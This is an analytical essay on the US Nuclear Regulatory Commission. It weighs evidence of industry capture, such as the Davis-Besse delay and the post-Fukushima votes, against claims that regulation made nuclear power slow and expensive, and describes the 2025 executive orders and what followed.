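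People allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore give a falsifiable account of what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that the industry benefited isn't enough, since a regulator can help a company by mistake. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which neighbours heard a son quarrel with his father days before the father's death, which is enough to suspect the son but not to convict him.

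They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation or with a wholly new agency, from weak capture, in which industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them.

The hardest part of judging whether the industry captured the NRC is choosing a standard for the public interest. In a ProMarket article, Moss's co-author suggests using the statutes Congress has passed. For the NRC, that standard is "adequate protection", which Congress left the agency to define, so the NRC could hardly fail it. A more useful standard is whether the NRC followed its own safety goals and the advice of its technical staff and outside reviewers, though the staff and reviewers can be wrong too.

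### A senator and the budget

In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, chaired the subcommittee that set the NRC's funding. Some utilities complained to him that the agency was too keen on new rules and was citing plants for minor infractions. He told the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, that he intended to cut the agency's budget by a third. The Princeton researchers von Hippel and Schoeppner take this account from Domenici's own book in *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*. Domenici wrote that, as a result, the NRC streamlined its hearings, improved its inspections and moved to risk-based regulation. Von Hippel and Schoeppner write that the NRC's staff still remember the episode as a "near-death experience".

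In June 1998, NRC Chairman Jackson publicly protested major cuts to the agency's "vital health and safety mission" the day before the Senate Appropriations Committee was due to consider them (Jackson, 1998, *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

This is the clearest evidence of industry pressure reaching the NRC, because the politician who applied it took credit for it. He may have taken too much credit, since Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel (2017) describe in Science a gradual move towards numerical estimates of risk over several decades. It is also unclear whether the change harmed the public. Under risk-based regulation, inspectors concentrate on the equipment whose failure would do the most harm, which is sensible if the estimates are good. Lyman and colleagues do not object to that principle, but they think the NRC's estimates are poor and that the agency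 ignores how uncertain they are.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, later became a test of how the NRC weighed safety against a company's costs. In spring 2001, the operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around several of the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. The NRC had known for years about lengthwise cracks in such tubes and thought them tolerable. But a crack around a tube could make it snap off and let the cooling water escape.

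That August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection meant shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel anyway. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December. The agency had issued such an order to an operating power plant only once, in 1987, after it discovered control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It never issued the Davis-Besse order, and instead agreed with the company on a shutdown date of 16 February, about halfway between the dates each had wanted.

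The inspection found three cracked tubes, much as the staff had predicted. It also found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid, which nobody at the NRC had expected. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through the cracks and eaten through the lid's six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditor, the corrosion had probably gone on for years. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. If it had failed, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

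In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General found that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also thought the staff had come to demand absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant, although the rules required only a lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe.

Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for all five commissioners that the findings were mostly "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the August request had allowed companies to argue for a later date, and that the staff had agreed unanimously that six more weeks posed no significant safety concern. The staff had drafted the order in case FirstEnergy failed to make its argument, he explained. He added that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had expected, and that it was unfair to blame them for corrosion they didn't know about.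 Meserve conceded only that the staff should have documented their reasoning sooner and made sure they understood the company's extra precautions.

Meserve had a good answer on the corrosion but a weaker one on the decision. GAO's outside consultants found that the staff's risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted. The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so the staff used its guidance for licence amendments and didn't always follow it.

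By the NRC's own limits on risk, the delay went against the public interest, and FirstEnergy had asked for it. Still, Davis-Besse is better evidence of misplaced trust than of capture. The company asked openly, through a procedure open to every plant, and got about half the delay it wanted. One six-week concession isn't a consistent pattern. The NRC's more dangerous failure was missing the corrosion, which favours to the company don't explain well. Resident inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and clogging the air monitors, but hadn't recognized what it meant or fully passed it on. The NRC also inspected the plant less because it rated FirstEnergy a good performer.

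### The votes after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. An NRC task force made twelve recommendations that July. In March 2012 the commissioners ordered American plants to prepare for an indefinite loss of power and to install better gauges in their fuel pools. They also required stronger emergency vents at reactors like Fukushima's.

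Later proposals fared worse, largely because of the backfit rule, which the NRC applies to new requirements for plants that already have a licence. The agency has to show that a change would make a substantial difference to safety and that the benefits justify the cost. This test does not apply to changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing rules, and the NRC can impose changes required for adequate protection whatever they cost. Much therefore depends on whether the commissioners call an improvement necessary for adequate protection or merely desirable.

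| Date | Proposal | Staff's advice | Vote | Majority's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Treat all the post-Fukushima improvements as necessary for adequate protection | In favour | 4–1 against | Premature without more study, case by case |
| March 2013 | Require filters on emergency vents at 31 reactors | In favour | 3–2 to defer | More study needed, including of alternatives |
| Spring 2014 | Study further whether to move older spent fuel out of pools sooner | Against | 4–1 against | Risk too small to justify the cost |
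| January 2019 | Require plants to protect against newly calculated floods and earthquakes | In favour | 3–2 against | Not justified under the backfit rule, and reviews of each plant would continue |

The dispute over vent filters comes closest to capture. Fukushima-type reactors have small containment buildings, and in an accident operators may have to release gas to keep the building from bursting. A filter would hold back most of the radioactivity. The staff admitted that the benefits they could measure didn't cover the cost, which the industry put at $15–20 million per reactor, according to National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters* (2013). But the staff argued that the last barrier between a melting core and the public deserved extra weight. Most European reactors already had to have filters.

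The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying organization, wrote to the NRC that this reasoning would set a "serious negative precedent". Republicans on the House committee that oversaw the agency also objected, and one Democratic commissioner joined the two Republicans in voting to defer. The industry had campaigned against a safety measure that the staff recommended, and it got most of what it wanted.

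However, the commissioners who voted to defer could defend their decision by citing independent experts. Macfarlane (2013), then the NRC's chairman, told Congress that the staff would draft a rule and consider both filters and an alternative endorsed by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), under which plants would use existing systems to reduce releases by a similar amount. That defence weakened in August 2015, when the commissioners voted three to one against even seeking public comment on filters, according to TMIA's *Markey*, a page from the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. Weak capture seems the most likely explanation, though nobody has shown that the letters changed a vote.

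The spent fuel decision has a different problem. Used fuel has to cool under water for several years, and American utilities pack their pools tightly to put off buying dry storage casks. If a packed pool lost its water, the fuel could catch fire. NRC staff estimated the yearly chance of a fire at roughly one in 200,000 per reactor, or about one in 10,000 over a reactor's remaining licensed life. In one of their calculations, looser packing would avoid about $700 billion of damage from such a fire. A one-in-10,000 chance of avoiding that damage is worth about $70 million per reactor, which is more than the roughly $50 million the casks would have cost.

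But the staff's official figure for the benefit was only $6.6 million. Von Hippel and Schoeppner trace most of the gap to three assumptions. The calculation ignored all damage more than 50 miles from the plant, although in the staff's analysis of a large release at Peach Bottom, 84 per cent of the people who would have to move lived farther away than that. It used a dollar value for radiation doses that the NRC hadn't updated since 1995, and it discounted future benefits by 7 per cent a year. The staff also left out terrorism. A National Academy of Sciences panel, on which von Hippel sat, found errors in the analysis too.

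An NRC spokesman, who hadn't read the Science paper, told Vice that there "simply wasn't any appreciable risk to mitigate". The staff had used a screening test that counts only the health risks to people living near a plant and assumes that most of them leave in time. Von Hippel and Schoeppner calculate that the country's plants could pass this test even if one of them had a major release every four years. Their result is a damaging criticism of the method but much weaker evidence of capture, because the commissioners were following their staff's advice and no one has shown that the industry chose the assumptions. Lyman and colleagues, who do call it capture, claim only that pressure from utilities and Congress "appears" to be part of the cause.

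The 2019 vote more closely resembles the vote on filters. After Fukushima, the NRC had told plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with current information. About two-thirds of them faced floods or other water hazards greater than they were designed for, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The staff's draft rule of December 2016 would have required protection against the recalculated hazards. That month, two senators who oversaw the NRC wrote to demand "strict application and adherence to the Backfit Rule".

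Three commissioners removed the requirement. According to *Staff Requirements*, the NRC secretary's record of the decision, they reasoned that the 2012 orders already ensured adequate protection and that the staff could still order changes at individual plants once they finished reviewing the new hazards (Vietti-Cook, 2019). Commissioner Jeff Baran, who dissented, accused the majority of deciding to "gut" the rule. Stephen Burns, the other dissenter, pointed out that the Fukushima accident happened because the operator and its regulator had failed to act on new knowledge about floods.

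Burns had the better argument, since it makes little sense to require plants to recalculate a hazard but not to protect against it. The final rule would cost about $110,000 per site, compared with $1.7 million for the version the NRC proposed in 2015, and neither is much money for a nuclear plant. In their comments on the rule, plant owners had asked for more flexibility. But commissioners who sincerely believed in the backfit rule would probably have voted the same way without lobbying, so the case for capture is plausible but unproven.

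### Jaczko against his colleagues

Gregory Jaczko, the chairman from 2009 to 2012, cast the lone vote for making all the post-Fukushima improvements mandatory. A list of such votes kept by the Office of Senator Markey (2011), and extended into 2012, includes at least ten on which Jaczko voted alone. He opposed giving plants more time to comply with fire protection rules, which some had already put off for years. He wanted the NRC to set its own requirements for screening workers at reactor construction sites, while his colleagues preferred a voluntary scheme run by the Nuclear Energy Institute. In February 2012 he voted against licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia because the licence did not require the post-Fukushima improvements.

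Edward Markey was a critic of the NRC and Jaczko had once worked for him, so the list is a one-sided case against the majority. It is also openly selective. Some of its entries are evidence against the idea that the majority simply ignored experts. Four days after the tsunami, for example, the majority rejected ACRS advice about running reactors at higher power, but did so on the staff's recommendation.

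Some of Jaczko's supporters saw the 2011 letter from his four colleagues as a move against him for being too strict, understandably, since the four were outvoting him on Fukushima in the same months. But two of the four were Democrats like him, and the complaints were about his treatment of the staff and the ACRS. According to Stein, a report by congressional Republicans also suggested that he had withheld information from the other commissioners. The four were already winning votes four to one, so they had little need to remove him for that reason, though the chairman's control of the staff gave them another motive. Stein doesn't describe the industry playing any part. Jaczko could have been often right about safety and also a bad manager.

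### Jobs and information

A nuclear regulator needs people who understand reactors, and many such people have worked for the industry or expect to. The NRC's first chairman, William Anders, later ran General Electric's nuclear products division. Moves like this give regulators a reason to please a future employer. However, Carpenter and Moss warn against treating a job change as proof of capture, even when a commissioner leaves for a company soon after voting in its favor. Showing capture would require evidence that people who later joined the industry voted or inspected differently from those who didn't.

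The NRC's dependence on the industry for information is easier to document. A plant's staff typically write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention, and a few resident inspectors can check only some of them. When GAO criticized the NRC over Davis-Besse, the agency replied that it had to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information. That was true, but it means a company that misjudges its own plant's condition can unintentionally mislead the regulator.

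The industry has also pressed for fewer inspections. Truthdig's *Nuclear Agency Weighs Reducing Inspections to Cut Costs* reports considerable disagreement among NRC staff over whether to reduce them. Plant owners' fees cover most of the agency's budget, but Congress controls the spending, so Domenici's threat was more effective than any a utility could have made.

Pressure from the White House is different from capture by the industry. CNN reported a proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent to meet the Trump administration's goals. Industry groups were among those who objected when the White House dismissed Commissioner Hanson in 2025, according to Utility Dive.

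### The case against capture

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. That is evidence that regulation has worked, or at least hasn't failed badly, but it is weaker than it seems. The country's plants have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. Even if each reactor had a one in 1,500 chance of melting down every year, which would be alarmingly high, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no meltdowns over that period. Near misses such as Davis-Besse are therefore at least as informative about the quality of regulation as the absence of meltdowns.

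The industry's complaints are also some evidence against capture. Joe Colvin, who led the Nuclear Energy Institute, told a Senate subcommittee that NRC procedures were consistently "overly prescriptive", and Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus* reports that he asked Congress to authorize the agency's budget one year at a time. An industry that controlled its regulator wouldn't need to ask Congress for help. But complaining is easy, and Colvin's request would have given Congress a new chance to press the NRC every year.

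The industry's spending is better evidence of whether it captured the NRC. The industry says it has spent more than $4 billion, or about $40 million per reactor, on equipment for extreme events, much of it to comply with orders from the commissioners it is said to have captured. Japanese utilities were spending far more, around $1 billion per reactor, though they also face worse earthquakes and tsunamis.

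The backfit rule can also be defended on principle. A utility that borrows billions to build a plant under one set of rules has some right to expect that the NRC won't rewrite them for a trivial gain in safety. Every regulator has to stop requiring improvements at some point, and a published cost test is more transparent than a private judgement about what a company can afford. The rule also lets the NRC ignore cost whenever adequate protection is at stake. This defence is persuasive as long as the NRC calculates costs and benefits fairly. When it leaves out benefits beyond an arbitrary 50 miles from the plant, the rule favours the owners of existing plants, even if nobody intended it to.

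None of this is close to strong capture, because the public would plainly be worse off without the NRC's inspectors, licensing reviews and 2012 orders. Weak capture is the best explanation for some of the NRC's decisions about new requirements for existing plants, and the decision on filters is the most convincing example.

The 1974 split ended the AEC's most direct conflict of interest, since the NRC's commissioners could debate filters without considering the effect on a reactor programme of their own. But a utility that failed to persuade the NRC could still go to the senators who controlled its budget and confirmed its commissioners, and there were more such senators after Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

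## Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make nuclear power slow and expensive?

Supporters of nuclear power usually complain that the NRC regulated so heavily that the country almost stopped building reactors, which is the opposite of the complaint about capture. President Trump gave the standard numbers in his May 2025 order on the agency. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorized 133 reactors that companies later finished, but only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, also counts only two reactors in nearly 40 years under the old licensing process.

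Those numbers cover only what companies built, and the NRC allowed more than that. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) records that since the mid-1990s the agency had certified seven new designs and completed licence reviews for 14 new reactors. Companies began building only four of the 14. They finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that they abandoned the other two, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, in 2017, after $9 billion had been spent.

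Slow licensing can't fully explain why ten licensed reactors weren't built. The NRC could still be at fault if its rules made those reactors too expensive to build, or if the prospect of a long review kept other companies from applying.

### NuScale and Oklo

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, applied on the last day of 2016 for approval of a small reactor that circulates its cooling water without pumps. NRC staff set a 42-month schedule and met it, finishing their safety review in August 2020. The commissioners did not certify the design until January 2023, about six years after the application.

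NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and more than two million hours of labour to prepare the application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. The NRC's own fees were much smaller, though people often quote that sum as the price of the agency's approval. NEI, the industry's lobbying organization, put NuScale's expected bill for the review at $55–65 million, on top of $12 million for eight years of discussions before it applied (NEI 2018, slides). Together, these fees come to about a seventh of the company's spending. The Department of Energy had also agreed to cover up to half the cost of certification, to a limit of $217 million (GAO).

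It is hard to say how much of the remainder the NRC caused, because nobody has published a breakdown. Any company has to design and test a reactor before selling it, as the NRC pointed out in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) about a similar figure of $800 million for another design. But some of NuScale's two million hours must have gone into analyses that only a regulator would have asked for.

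The NRC's staff reviewed the case afterward and found fault with both NuScale and the agency. NuScale had applied before it finished the design. It was still testing an important valve in the emergency cooling system, and the tests led to many changes that the staff then had to review. The company also asked for 60 days to answer each question instead of the 30 the staff proposed, and met that deadline only about 70 per cent of the time. The NRC never gave NuScale an estimate of how many hours it would bill, and did not notice early enough that it was exceeding its internal estimates. It had divided the work among specialists who did not always know how much their piece mattered to the safety of the whole plant.

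NuScale complained mainly that nobody outside the review could settle a disagreement with the staff. It asked for an appeal process, saying that without one the burden "steadily increased from one applicant to the next" whether or not the new demands improved safety. The NRC refused because applicants could already take a dispute to senior managers or the commissioners. That answer is weak, because a company that needs the staff's approval, and pays for their time, will hesitate to take a dispute to their superiors.

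NuScale's approval did not lead to a completed plant either. The company and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first planned plant in November 2023, after its estimated cost had risen and too few customers had signed up for the power.

Oklo, a California start-up, is the other case that critics often bring up. In March 2020 it applied to build and run the Aurora, a reactor of only 1.5 megawatts, in Idaho. The NRC denied the application almost 22 months later, in January 2022, and gave its reasons in a letter to the company, *Oklo Inc* (2022). Oklo had claimed that the Aurora needed no safety-grade equipment to control the reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material. The staff asked how the company had worked out the worst accident it considered credible, and received what they called conceptual information instead of a method that others could repeat.

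The delay was partly Oklo's choice. It had met the NRC's staff only a few times before applying, and in December 2020 it asked them to pause the review. In July 2021 it sent two general reports on its methods, which the staff judged incomplete even after Oklo revised them. The company said in POWER's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* that it was eager to keep working with the agency, which had left it free to apply again.

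The NRC's mistake was probably to be too accommodating. Its staff saw the gaps in Oklo's application within three months. Normally they would have told the company to fill them before any review began, but instead they created a two-step process for Oklo and expected the first step to take five months. Refusing the application in June 2020 would have saved everyone money. One could still argue that a reactor about a thousandth the size of an ordinary one deserves a simpler test, and the agency had no rules written for such a reactor.

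### Rules for a different kind of reactor

The NRC's two existing sets of licensing rules (Parts 50 and 52) were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. A company with a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for its design, and then argue about what should replace them. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any technology, as Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains. Such rules specify how safe a plant must be and give the designer more choice in how to meet that standard.

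The result, Part 53, took seven years. The staff sent the commissioners a draft in March 2023, and the commissioners took about a year to vote on it and ask for changes. The NRC finished the rule in March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline at the end of 2027 (Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026)). It took effect on 29 April, and companies may still use the older rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC officials expect the rule to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying. No company has yet gone through the whole process, so these forecasts are untested.

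The year that the draft spent with the commissioners was typical. Besides the 270-day average already mentioned, Stein found that the commissioners have finished only 20 per cent of their votes on time since 2019. These votes were on policies and rules that the staff had submitted, so the delays did most harm to companies whose designs needed new rules. A rule on emergency planning for advanced reactors waited more than 18 months and advanced only after outside groups urged the commissioners to vote.

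Vacancies on the commission slow its decisions. When only three of the five seats are filled, one member can block a decision by not voting (a "pocket veto"). Blocking a full commission this way takes three members. Stein, of the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, told Utility Dive that a full commission handles votes almost twice as efficiently as a commission of three. Presidents who don't nominate commissioners and senators who don't confirm them are therefore responsible for some of the delay.

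### What does a year cost?

The NRC charged applicants $317 an hour for staff time in fiscal 2024. It reports an average of 179,395 staff hours for certifying a design and 89,261 for a combined licence (NRC). At the 2024 rate, that is about $57 million for the design and $28 million for the licence, or $85 million for both.

Because the NRC bills by the hour, each extra question from a reviewer costs the applicant twice, first for the reviewer's time and then for the engineers who have to answer. The question costs the reviewer nothing and may protect them from criticism later. Nobody inside the NRC has to weigh the applicant's cost, though there is no reason to think that staff drag out reviews for the money, since Congress decides what the agency can spend. The NRC also bills for meetings held before an application, which staff say prevent problems like Oklo's.

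The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that favours advanced reactors, argues that the fees slow innovation and points out that the Federal Aviation Administration charges nothing for licensing. The case for fees is that a company should pay for the review of a product it hopes to sell, and that paying by the hour gives it a reason to submit a finished design. That case is weaker for a start-up, which has nothing to sell until it has a licence.

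For a utility building a large plant, however, the fees are small compared with the interest on its debt. If a $10 billion plant is delayed for a year, the cost of the delay depends mostly on how much the owner has already spent. The table uses interest rates of 4 per cent, which is low but possible with cheap government finance, and 8 per cent.

| Spent when the delay begins | A year's interest at 4% | A year's interest at 8% |
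|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion, before construction | $20 million | $40 million |
| $5 billion, halfway through | $200 million | $400 million |
| $10 billion, plant finished | $400 million | $800 million |

At 4 per cent interest, a finished plant that stands idle for a year costs its owner almost five times the fees for both reviews, not counting lost electricity sales. A year's delay before construction costs less than a quarter of those fees. A slow design review before construction is therefore a nuisance to a utility, though it may put a start-up out of business, while a new requirement imposed halfway through construction can ruin any company.

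### How much of the cost was regulation?

In the 1970s, new requirements often arrived during construction. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) cites energy analyst Charles Komanoff's count of the official guides on acceptable design and construction, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many applied to plants that companies were already building, and crews sometimes had to tear out finished work. The rise began under the AEC, so the 1974 split didn't cause it.

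Some of these rules were worth having. A fire in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through a room full of cables, and stricter fire rules followed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives this example and concedes that nobody knows whether the new rules as a whole were worth their cost. It also says that the effect of regulation is difficult to separate from the effects of bad management and design decisions, though several groups of researchers have tried.

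Eash-Gates and colleagues compared the "overnight" costs (construction costs without interest) of 107 American reactors. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't help. In three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

Detailed accounts for one Westinghouse design cover 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 per cent of the increase in its cost. Pielke links that figure to reviews and mid-construction changes that the NRC required. But the people who compiled the accounts also blamed companies for starting to build before the engineering was advanced enough, so 72 per cent is too high an estimate of the regulator's share.

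The team made a more direct estimate for the containment building, which more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of that rise to inspectors and safety checks interrupting the work. Other causes included badly organized sites and a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. Safety was one reason for the new design, which cools itself without pumps in an emergency, so the full effect of safety requirements was probably above 30 per cent. The estimate also depends on the team's judgement about what caused each change, and the structure they modelled accounts for only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's cost.

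The decline in labour productivity is ambiguous evidence of the NRC's role. The amount of steel and concrete that crews installed per hour fell five or six times as fast in nuclear construction as in construction generally, with a steep drop just after Three Mile Island. The timing suggests that the NRC's response to the accident was partly responsible. But researchers who interviewed craft workers found that the workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and crews with clashing schedules. Those are mostly failures of management, although repeated design changes make it harder for managers to have the right materials ready on time.

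A newer model gives the regulator a smaller share. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared a well-run American plant of 1987 with a typical one, which cost $1.31 billion more with interest and took 26 months longer. They assigned the extra cost as follows:

- design and management: 40.6 per cent
- construction subcontractors: 26.1 per cent
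- the regulator: 22.2 per cent
- equipment suppliers: 11.2 per cent

The regulator accounted for 13 per cent of the delay, or about three and a half months. These figures are less exact than they look because they depend on assumed levels of competence for each group. A bigger limitation is that the well-run plant also had to meet the NRC's rules. The difference between the two plants excludes whatever those rules added to both, so Forsyth and colleagues measured how much regulation contributed to overruns but not its total cost.

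*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose far more in the United States than elsewhere and fell in South Korea, which suggests that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power. American plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

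Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, bluntly criticized the study, objecting that overnight costs leave out interest, which adds a lot to the cost of a plant that takes a decade to build. The Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. In almost every other country, they argued, the study's own data showed costs rising from the 1970s onwards. They agreed that Three Mile Island raised American costs, partly through stricter regulation.

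The critics are right that the comparison leaves out interest, and right to be wary of the Korean data. But leaving out interest probably makes the American cost increase look too small, because the American plants took so much longer to build. The comparison also can't separate the regulator's effect from other differences between the countries. South Korea had one utility that built the same design repeatedly, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from four manufacturers.

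St. Lucie 2 in Florida is especially hard to explain if the NRC alone made nuclear power slow and expensive. The plant was under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened, yet its owner finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the Lovering study. Some other plants built under the same regulator in the same years cost more than three times as much.

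The two studies that estimate the regulator's share put it between a fifth and a third, but they measure different things. The AEC and the NRC seem to have made American reactors substantially more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly by changing requirements during construction. The companies building the reactors seem to have raised costs at least as much.

### Demand, gas and Vogtle

Utilities also had reasons to stop ordering reactors that had nothing to do with the NRC. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had planned for. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Interest rates in the 1980s were also far above the 4 per cent in the table, which made every delay more expensive.

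Cheap natural gas later did similar harm. It threatened even plants that had been licensed for decades and whose construction was long since paid off, and owners closed several that they could have applied to keep running. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who calls the current overhaul of the NRC an experiment to test the theory that overregulation held nuclear power back. Lyman expects gas and finance to matter more than regulation.

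Vogtle is the best recent evidence on construction, since it is the only project to get through the modern licensing process and into operation. Its two new reactors cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Pielke reports that the Department of Energy traced the overruns to four failures:

- components that failed inspection 40 to 80 per cent of the time and needed rework
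- factory-built modules that arrived late or incomplete
- engineering that was unfinished when construction began
- workers with no experience of building reactors, after a gap of 30 years

None of these was mainly the NRC's fault. The agency bears some blame, because the owners and contractors also disputed $800 million of costs from late regulatory approvals, according to Forsyth and colleagues. Even if the NRC caused all of those costs, they would account for only about 4 per cent of the overrun. The second reactor cost less than the first, which suggests American companies can still learn to build these plants if they build more than one.

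### What Congress did about it

Congress began to address the NRC's slowness well before 2025. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, the law that ordered Part 53, also told the agency to find ways to approve designs in stages and to set milestones it could keep. The NRC adopted standard review schedules under that law, with 36 months for an application like Oklo's.

Congress went further in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, telling the NRC to set deadlines for reviews, speed up certain applications and write guidance for very small reactors. It also cut the hourly rate the NRC charges advanced reactor companies, starting in October 2025. In the most debated change, it required the NRC to include in its mission statement a commitment to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

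That does not bring back the dual mandate in the AEC's form, since the NRC still has no reactor programme of its own to protect and no duty to find customers for anyone else's. But much depends on how commissioners read the word "unnecessarily". They could take it as an instruction to drop pointless paperwork, or as a reason to approve a design despite doubts about its safety.

The NRC was already getting faster. GAO's *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023) describes how the agency had reorganized its licensing offices and set up teams that would stay with an application throughout its review. In November 2024 the NRC issued construction permits for Hermes 2, a pair of test reactors in Tennessee, about 16 months after the company applied. In May 2025 it approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor less than two years after accepting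 the application. Both reviews were easier because the staff had recently reviewed a closely related design. Still, the NRC did most of this work before President Trump signed the order that set 18-month deadlines.

### Was independence the cause?

A president who could fire commissioners at will could speed up their votes by quickly ending a pocket veto. If protecting commissioners from dismissal made the NRC slow, removing that protection should make it faster, and the events of 2025 and 2026 might look like a sensible repair. But presidents already had the power to remove commissioners for inefficiency and never used it.

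Independence is a poor explanation for slow licence reviews. The staff do nearly all of the review work, and the for-cause clause never covered them. The commissioners also had the same legal protection during the first NuScale review as during most of the second, which took about half as long. White House control can also cause delays. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, and in February 2026 it was still waiting for White House approval, according to Camacho.

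The statute is more to blame. Congress required the hearings, the review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and the recovery of costs through fees. For decades it asked the NRC whether plants were safe but rarely asked how much a year of delay had cost. Congress could have changed all of this without changing the commissioners' tenure.

The most convincing explanation is that people blamed the NRC for accidents but not for delay. If the agency approves a reactor that later melts down, there will be hearings, and reporters will name the official who signed the safety evaluation. If it spends another year reviewing a safe reactor, the company and its customers pay more, and other people may breathe smoke from a coal plant that runs longer as a result. Few of them will connect this with the NRC. A careful official will therefore ask for one more analysis, particularly when the applicant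 is paying for it.

That would also be true of an official whom the president could fire, as long as the president feared a meltdown more than a late power station. If the president cared more about getting reactors built, an agency under his control would have to worry more about delay than about accidents.

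## What did the 2025 executive orders demand, and what followed?

President Trump's order of 18 February 2025 gave the White House a say over the rules and spending of almost every independent agency, including the NRC. His order of 23 May directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite most of its regulations in the same time. By December 2026 the NRC was finishing some reviews faster and had loosened several rules, but it had missed both of Trump's deadlines for the rewrite. Much of its leadership had also changed.

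### White House review in practice

The February order exempted only the Federal Reserve's work on monetary policy. Besides requiring the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) to review rules and imposing controls on spending, the order set some less noticed requirements. The budget director sets performance standards for each agency's head and reports to the president on whether they meet them. Every agency must have a political appointee as its White House liaison. No employee may argue for a reading of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

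The requirement on legal interpretation could matter a great deal at the NRC, because Congress never defined "adequate protection". If an attorney general issued an opinion on how much protection the law requires, the staff who write safety evaluations would have to follow it, even though the answer depends heavily on engineering.

So far the White House has had more influence through OIRA, which reviews significant draft rules before the public sees them and again after the public has commented. In February 2026 the NRC told an association of state radiation officials that "how and when" it consulted outsiders had changed as a result. Camacho reports that drafts, including routine ones, become public only once the NRC and OIRA agree, and that the president decides if they can't. According to one person who knew about the discussions, OIRA wanted "no daylight between the White House and the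 NRC".

An early test was a rule that would regulate fusion machines differently from reactors that split atoms. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) shows that OIRA received the draft on 24 July 2025 and kept it for 211 days, until 20 February 2026. The delay worked against the administration's aims, because the rule would have helped a new industry.

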